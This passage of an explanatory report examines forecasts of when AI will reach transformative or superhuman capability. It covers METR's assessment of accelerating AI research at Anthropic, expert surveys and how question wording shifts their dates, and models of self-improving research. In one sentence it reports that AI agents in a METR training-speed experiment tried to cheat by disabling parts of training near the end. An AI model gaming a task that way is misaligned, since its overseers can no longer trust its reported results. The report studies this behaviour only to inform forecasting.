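With C unchanged, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra put the necessary speed-up of researchers at about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Cotra wrote that if such gains compound, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research further, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

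In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe a 1/3" if development doesn't slow (quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). By superintelligence he meant systems much better than people at almost everything. He was unsure whether it would come that soon, but he thought the chance was high enough to justify slowing down. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, previously led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

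He had changed his mind because of the evidence from METR and Anthropic, and because of how well AI had begun to do research in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

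Christiano also said there is no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years. His one-in-three estimate for a single year leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the text of three lectures, he warned that there is no quantitative model or comparable past event from which to calculate the risk of an AI takeover, so any number is somebody's opinion. The same caution applies to his estimate for superintelligence.

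### What the companies themselves predict

Heads of AI companies have been giving early dates for longer. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the goal as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company credit for making a prediction, but called it unlikely to come true and less precise than it should be. That post predates METR's report.

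Amodei himself was less definite in February 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises him as 90% confident that the country of geniuses will exist within ten years. He thought it might arrive within only a few years, or even in 2026. That is compatible with quite different timelines, since someone who gives 90% by 2036 could have a median of 2028 or 2032.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these forecasts. It needs investors to pay for its enormous computing costs, and the promise of systems that could do most human work makes it look more valuable. By November 2026 it had also filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. But the company has not invested as though it were certain of the early dates. Amodei says this is because a company whose revenue grows tenfold each year can go bankrupt if it builds for that growth and the growth comes a little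 late.

The companies also have information that outsiders lack. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if nobody at an AI company thought AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must be at least a little evidence in favour that some company researchers do expect it by then. They give this only a little weight, because many other researchers expect later dates.

### Objections to the growth curve

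Critics often say that the AI Futures model's results depend too much on whether the time horizon grows exponentially or superexponentially. Its authors agree that this choice can change the predictions enormously. They expect superexponential growth because they think AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The time horizon would then be infinite, which it could never become by doubling at a steady pace.

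A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called such curves "unphysical". He calculated that a software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering does ten years of it. An AI would therefore need a horizon of only a little more than ten years to be superhuman, and an ordinary exponential will reach that length.

This seems right, but it doesn't help the case for mid-century much. In the table above, steady four-month doublings lead to a ten-year horizon in July 2030, only 14 months after a one-year horizon. A more practical version of the argument that doublings will speed up is that someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one without learning many new skills, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires learning to plan and recover from mistakes. If that is true of AI too, later doublings should come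 faster, whether or not the curve reaches infinity.

The August switch to coding uplift was partly a reply to this criticism, since the authors think the shape of the curve matters much less for uplift. But AI companies don't publish uplift the way METR publishes time horizons, and outsiders can't easily check what employees say about their own productivity.

The forecasters use their own judgment to adjust the model's results. The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that its forecasts also rely on intuition, and that the model is useful partly because it combines more considerations than anyone could weigh in their head. In August 2026 the model gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for things the model leaves out. Lifland similarly adjusted an earlier model's result from December 2028 to 2030.

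### Objections to the jump from coding to everything else

Even if we could forecast coding ability perfectly, we still wouldn't know when AI will be able to do most human work. METR's tasks are mostly about software, which is also a large part of AI research. In a pilot study by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters considered what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought the pace of progress would then be more likely than not to triple, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The sceptics could therefore accept everything the AI Futures Project says about automated researchers and still expect TED-AI much later.

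The group replies that AI doesn't have to learn every job by practising it, because a SAR needs only to be good at AI research and can then work out how to build systems that learn law or management. The August model already allowed for some delays, such as the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms are useful. Halstead also imposed a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in about a quarter of his simulated futures, in case the model omitted some obstacles. The model also leaves out automated chip design and manufacturing, which would speed up progress.

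In a debate that Patel hosted at the end of November, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance would be reason enough to prepare for a transformed world.

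Patel long argued that AI models are less useful at work than their test scores suggest because they lack basic abilities to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still thinks it naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Yet he expects today's models to help build better ones, and he expects superintelligence by 2030.

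Alexander's dates were much later than those his former co-authors give now. In *My AI Opinions*, written in June 2026, he put the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He called the effect of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. He thought it might stall for lack of computing power, or progress might "go vertical".

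He also estimated the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gave a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. If TED-AI arrived at the end of 2027 and took ten years to spread, AI would not do half of all knowledge work until the late 2030s. The delay could be much shorter if the AI were good at organising its own adoption.

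## Definitions and question wording

Scott Alexander's dates for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and for AI that actually does half of them may be ten years apart. Quoting only one date could make him look like an optimist or a sceptic. Some of the wider disagreement about timelines probably also comes from people dating different milestones. Survey organisers have measured part of this effect by asking similar questions in different words.

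### Every task and every occupation

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected forecasts of HLMI from 1,714 people and forecasts of full automation of labour from 774, assigning the questions at random. Occupations seem to consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should therefore be able to do every occupation too. For any year t, this means

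P(full automation of labour by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The respondents' average forecasts break this rule by a wide margin, reaching 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour. In the 2022 round, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The gap was more than sixty years in 2016 and 56 years in the December 2024 round. According to Portfolio, the organisers could not explain the gap, though they thought differences in definitions and wording might contribute.

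The two sets of questions also differed in their instructions and preliminary questions. People who forecast HLMI had to assume that no major disruption would hold up science, while people who forecast full automation of labour had no such instruction. Before reaching the main question, the second group estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

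Fear of disruption is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, the forecast for full automation of labour reaches 20% only in 2051, when the forecast for HLMI is a little above 50%. If disruption were the only reason for the gap, respondents would have to believe it had about a 60% chance of delaying automation past 2051. That would make them about as worried about derailments as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

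Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey's other answers give this idea little support. Respondents expected it to take 17 years for AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house, 19 to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 22 to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. When asked which occupations would be automated last, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). These are mostly desk jobs, apart from some in healthcare.

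Some respondents may have forecast when employers would replace people, even though the instructions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, contains this mistake. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The preliminary questions may matter most. Respondents who have just picked the hardest job to automate have that obstacle in mind when they estimate a date for all jobs, while those asked about "every task" may picture a generally brilliant machine without looking for exceptions. If so, the HLMI date is probably too early for what the definition literally requires. An experiment could test this by asking people to name the hardest *task* before they forecast HLMI.

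Most readers see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and one also gave the date for full automation of labour.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI used two question formats. In one, respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the other, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years. The table gives the median answers, before any processing.

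| What respondents had to estimate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

People asked to name a year typically gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years, while those asked to name a probability gave it an even chance only within 40. The time to a 10% chance was also twice as long for the second group, at 10 years instead of 5. Grace and colleagues got a similar result after fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, with even odds after 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023.

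The effect extends beyond HLMI to forecasts of when retail sales will be automated. When asked for the probability of this happening by 2043, half of people gave 50% or less, but when asked for the year by which the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

It's unclear why this happens, but people may treat the years on the form as a hint about what is reasonable, so a question about 40 years from now makes a long wait seem normal. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. They have done this in every round, so the format can't explain why the dates moved closer between rounds, but it does leave a lot of doubt about any single date.

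Estimates of very small probabilities may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' typical estimate of the existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the researchers gave them the odds of some rare events for comparison. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but this result is still a reason to be cautious about the exact size of any estimate below 1%.

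The raw medians for full automation of labour have also fallen. They were 50, 100 and 200 years for the same three probabilities in the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 40, 70 and 100 years in 2023.

### Turning answers into a headline date

Each respondent gives only three numbers, so analysts have to fill in the rest of the forecast. The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues used has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly. The group result hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

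The method of averaging matters much more. The median probability given for full automation of labour within 20 years was 2%, but the mean was 12.3% because a minority gave high probabilities. For HLMI the two were closer, at 30% and 34.7%. Averaging years instead of probabilities gives absurd results. The mean number of years until an even chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

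Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to confident forecasts. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes the geometric mean 0% or 100% too.

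Adamczewski preferred to take the median of everyone's curves, and he combined the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight. The table's rows for the separate milestones use the original method. His software gave a 50% date of 2110 for full automation of labour, compared with the published 2116.

| Milestone and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
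| Full automation of labour, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

By 2500 most of the fitted curves for full automation of labour are close to 100%, but a minority stay so low that the mean does not reach 80% until 2843. That date therefore does not mean that a typical researcher expects to wait eight centuries. The median is less affected by extreme curves, so it rises more slowly than the mean at the start, when a minority are already confident, and faster in the later years, when a minority are still doubtful.

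For each milestone separately, the mean and the median give almost the same 50% date, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from combining the questions. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining them was an improvement, and had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. His 2073 date is a reasonable summary for someone who thinks both questions describe the same event, but is less useful for someone who thinks one group misunderstood its question, because it would then mix good answers with bad ones.

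### Forecasting what a panel will think

In LEAP's early surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would then say each scenario best matched reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any software engineer. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, so experts appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance.

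A critic objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Suppose a forecaster is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". Another forecaster could give the same answer because he sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will.

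The figure does still set an upper limit. Let X be the share of panelists who choose "rapid", and suppose that 23% is its average over all the futures an expert considers possible. Then

P(X ≥ 50%) ≤ 23% / 50% = 46%

The probability that at least half the panel chooses "rapid" could therefore be anything from 0% to 46%.

The critic also complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected less had no better option than "slow". One of the institute's researchers replied that "best match" covered such cases, and that describing every possible future would have made the survey too long. Asking about the panel's later judgement also let the institute reward accurate forecasts of something with no objective measure. The institute nevertheless accepted the correction,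 and by early December 2025 it had reworded its report and online summary to describe the 23% as an expected share of panelists.

The mistake doesn't affect LEAP's later date for AGI in the same way, because the experts gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, not an expected share of votes. The format may still make the date later, because long after a system exists, people can disagree about whether it meets a definition. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, more than a fifth of AI researchers thought AGI already existed and most did not, although they all had the same definition. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts, already existed.

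Later forecasts of similar scenarios don't show how much the format mattered. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance and moderate progress 47%. The figure for rapid progress is lower than LEAP's original headline suggested, but it comes only from economists, while LEAP's panel is much broader.

### What each requirement adds

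The milestones differ in whether they include physical work, how much the AI may cost, and whether it must be widely used or only has to exist.

| Milestone | Physical work | Cost limit | Existence or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AGI | Included | $25 an hour | At work on a large scale |
| HLMI | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Feasible |
| Full automation of labour | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Feasible |
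| AGI in LEAP | Mostly excluded | Five times the cost of human labour | On sale, and most of the panel agrees |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Excluded | No hourly price | Good enough for an AI company to prefer it |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Excluded | No hourly price | Exists |

No survey has changed one of these requirements at a time, so the evidence of how many years each adds is only indirect. The ESPAI answers suggest that requiring physical work added little in 2023, when respondents expected AI to be able to wire houses before it could write good research papers. AI's recent success in mathematics suggests that they had the order wrong. A milestone that includes physical work may now come years after one that doesn't, though how much later depends on progress in robotics.

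The cost limit probably matters less than it seems when costs are falling fast. If running costs halved every two years, a system would meet LEAP's limit about 4.6 years before it became as cheap as a person, because a fivefold reduction takes 2.3 halvings. If costs halved every year, the difference would be 2.3 years. The limit matters far more if efficiency still has to improve by a factor of 100,000, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought.

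Judging by the history of electricity, the wait for wide adoption could add the most time to forecasts of transformative AI. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) can't show how much, because it told respondents to ignore adoption.

ESPAI offers a rough comparison between AI research and everything else. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper by 2042 and to reach HLMI by 2047, only five years later. Writing one good paper is easier than replacing a company's best researchers, so the gap between a SAR and HLMI would probably be even smaller. So if respondents had forecast the AI Futures Project's milestone, their estimate would still have been far from the project's.

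### How much of the gap is left

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps can be used to estimate how much their demanding milestone contributes to their 0.4%. The next table shows the result of removing their requirements one after another while keeping their other probabilities unchanged.

| Requirement removed, in addition to those above it | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 0.7% |
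| Running costs below $25 an hour | 4.2% |
| Massive expansion of chip and power production | 9% |
| Learning faster than humans | 23% |
| Avoiding all five derailments | 60% |

The first three removals bring the milestone closer to TED-AI, which could exist in small numbers at high cost. They raise the probability 23-fold. That increase probably overstates the effect of the definition, because an AI that costs too much to run can't do much research either, and a chip shortage slows development as well as deployment. Removing fast learning goes further than a change of wording justifies, since intellectual jobs also take practice. Removing the derailments changes the conditions of the forecast, although AI Futures does something similar by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

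So a large part of the difference between 0.4% and near-certainty by 2043 could come from the two sides forecasting different things. The difference in timing is much harder to explain this way. Even the 60% in the last row, spread evenly over the twenty years from 2023, is only about 4.5% a year, while AI Futures gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving within about fourteen months. Events since 2023 must account for some of this difference, but wording can't account for much of it, because the format that doubled the ESPAI respondents' wait would only turn AI Futures' fourteen months into a little over two years.

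People also disagree widely when they forecast the same thing at the same time. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then, compared with 5% of American workers, though this gap is partly because the two groups have different jobs.

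The public may simply know less about AI, but specialists disagree in the same way. In a November 2026 debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast the same event by the same date, but Kokotajlo's probability was more than twice Erdil's.

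## Software: new ideas and AI's effect on its own development

Kokotajlo and Erdil are forecasting the same thing, so their different probabilities must come from different beliefs about the technology. Much of that disagreement is about software. AI still lacks some abilities, and today's training methods may not be able to provide them. If so, the arrival date of transformative AI depends on how quickly researchers find better methods, and AI now does part of that research.

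### Whether present methods are enough

AI companies train a model to predict huge amounts of text and other data. They then train it on tasks such as programming and reward it for good results. Scaling means doing the same with larger models, more data and more computation.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn every job quickly, because people learn many skills from sequential feedback. They act, see what happens, and only then know what to try next. Suppose a manager has to run ten projects, each lasting a year, to become good at the job. A thousand copies of an AI could run a thousand projects at once and pool what they learned, but after a year they would have had only one chance to learn from their results, and adding more computers wouldn't change that.

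AI might learn so much from the thousand projects that it hardly needs a second round. It can also learn from records of past projects or from accurate simulations. But nobody has an accurate simulation of how customers or patients will behave, so the argument still applies to jobs whose results take months to appear.

In a 2025 survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Such doubts don't imply a late date, as the Cybernews poll showed. The companies also keep changing their methods as they scale up, for example by training models to reason through a problem before they answer.

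Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about how the world works to foresee the results of its actions. He favours systems that learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data. If he is right, companies could keep improving their current models for years and still not have AI that can do most jobs.

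The AI systems of 2026 make this harder to believe than it was in 2023. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, recalls that in late 2023 Anthropic's Claude was a chatbot that couldn't process photos. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. In 2026 the company's Mythos model found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

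Rodriguez adds that AI is now solving Millennium Prize Problems, famous math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The institute awards a prize only if mathematicians generally accept the proof and at least two years have passed since its publication, so no solution from 2026 can have met that standard yet. A computer can check a proof much sooner if someone writes it in a formal language, but people still have to confirm that the formal version states the right problem.

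Even if all these proofs are correct, mathematics and security research suit AI unusually well. Checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so AI can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. The results are good evidence that current methods can produce new ideas, but we can't infer much from them about jobs with slow feedback. They may be more relevant to AI research, where an experiment can often test an idea within hours or days. If AI can help find the missing methods, LeCun and the people who expect AGI soon could both be partly right.

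### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay for the study but gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

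METR received internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and records of how much code people wrote and how much the company spent on AI agents. It conducted about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR did not ask to try these models itself.

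The study's independence and scope had some limits. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and, partway through the study, dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Most of the team at METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which the news agency AP describes as those a computer program or a language model can grade. METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. Progress depends heavily on computation, and each improvement tends to take more research than the last, so a much faster pace would require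 a remarkable increase in something else.

### What the benchmarks can support

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval makes the result look more precise than it is. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

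The philosopher Toby Ord offered another explanation, which Rodriguez calls the strongest objection she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Adjusted for this jump, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility about Mythos and suggested that progress might slow again with later models.

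The unreleased models are a partial answer to Ord. If Mythos had been a single jump, the models after it should have improved at the old rate. But adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but checking it against public data convinced him.

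The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were just the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. This is a fair reply, but readers who accept it have to trust evidence they can't examine.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's progress did not speed up because the company was increasing its training computation faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, so with AI's contribution alone the pace would be

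1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

It would be about 1.3 with Ord's estimate of 1.4 and the same 80%, and 1.45 with the original 1.9 and an AI share of only half. AI would still speed up research in both cases, but by much less than the headline suggests.

The timing is evidence that AI played a large role. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main one later.

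Staff reports of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. The twelvefold gain that Cotra cited came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with emoji. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, wording and coarse answer options. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

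Counting code avoids the problem of people misjudging their own productivity, but the amount of code is an imperfect measure of it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents more than double a researcher's total output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

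So far AI has mostly helped people do research and has not done the most important work alone. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" in several parts of model training, which suggested to METR that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

In an earlier METR experiment on autonomous research, AI agents had modest results when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents were worth using only up to a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas people had put in an estimated $250,000 of effort. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end. The newest model tested was a version behind the strongest systems of summer 2026, so the result may already be out of date.

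### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR could tell readers that its conclusions depended on this material, but could not disclose it. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

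Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

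Anthropic's public estimate of how fast it is improving was lower than METR's, although a company about to sell shares might have been expected to exaggerate. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, but one indicator in the private version implied 1.97, by METR's calculation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

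Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a lower figure. Its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and the company has said it will have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in its share prospectus that it has crossed its threshold.

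### When faster research keeps getting faster

If research doubles in speed, it may not accelerate further. As in the AI Futures model, it keeps accelerating only if better AI speeds it up more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

Suppose a company measures its software by how much computation it needs to reach a given level of ability. Halving that amount is one doubling of efficiency. Let m be how many times more research labour the company has after each doubling, because it can run more copies of its AI and each copy is more capable. Let h be how many times more research each doubling takes than the one before, because ideas are getting harder to find. Finally, w is the weight of labour in research, between 0 and 1, with the rest of the weight on computers for experiments. If the company adds no computers,

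time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h / m^w

Progress accelerates if m^w is larger than h, and slows if it is smaller. The table uses invented values, with m at 4, h at 1.6 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months, if labour has half the weight | Months, if labour has a quarter of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6.8 |
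| Third | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 9.8 |

If labour has half the weight, quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, which more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If labour has a quarter of the weight, quadrupling it speeds up research only 1.4 times, because the AI researchers, though just as capable, spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Harder ideas could also stop the acceleration. At an h of 2.5, each doubling would take longer than the last even with labour at half the weight.

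If the company also doubled its computers for experiments each time efficiency doubled, progress would accelerate in both cases. But it would have to double them in six months, then again in about three or four months, and then even faster, and no supplier could keep up with that for long.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Even if METR is right, a year without bottlenecks would not show that h stays below m^w for the five or ten doublings that an explosive acceleration might take. Outsiders can't estimate h for Anthropic, because the company redacted the figures on algorithmic progress.

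Cotra points out that AI's help must keep growing just to keep research at twice its old speed, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner while the number of human researchers grows only at the usual rate. If AI is the main cause of the speedup, a doubled pace that lasts for many months is therefore evidence that AI's contribution is still increasing.

Erdil and his business partner Tamay Besiroglu doubt that more intelligence can produce so much of the progress. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a conversation with Patel, Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. In the terms of the example, he thinks research labour has a low weight and many other things have to grow along with it. His comparison is more persuasive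 for the whole economy than for a single AI company, which can change its own methods without waiting for changes in farming or law.

### Spending as an alternative explanation

According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI.

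Ordinary company growth can speed up algorithmic progress a lot without any help from AI. In the simple formula that Cotra used, where labour and experimental computation matter equally, a company that doubles both its researchers and its computers for experiments also doubles its pace of algorithmic progress. METR's confident statement about computation covers only the computers that train models, not computers for experiments, new staff or purchased data. METR examined staff numbers and several of these other inputs before arriving at 80%, but it is much less confident in that estimate.

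The two analyses may also count the same thing under different names. When Anthropic spends more on running Claude as a research assistant, an economist can record a larger input while METR records a contribution from AI. Both descriptions would be correct, but they would lead to different forecasts, because a company can't increase its spending ever faster for long. When budgets stop growing so quickly, progress should slow if spending was the main cause, but could continue at the faster pace if better AI was.

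Naam, a technology writer, adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up with the leading companies. A company can improve quickly for a while by copying known techniques, without advancing the state of the art. This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, but it fits the unreleased models less well, since they are better than anything the public has seen.

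### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's main evidence is AI's performance outside benchmarks. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its AI succeeded at real internal tasks of different lengths, and it extended them in November. Google published a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

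Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI, at about nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, at about six hours. METR had expected some difference, because an expert who knows a project well can finish a task much faster than the generally skilled programmers it timed, but it estimated that difference at no more than about tenfold.

A constant 33-fold gap would amount to only about 20 months of progress at four months per doubling. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If that continues, dates based on extending the benchmark trend could be many years too early.

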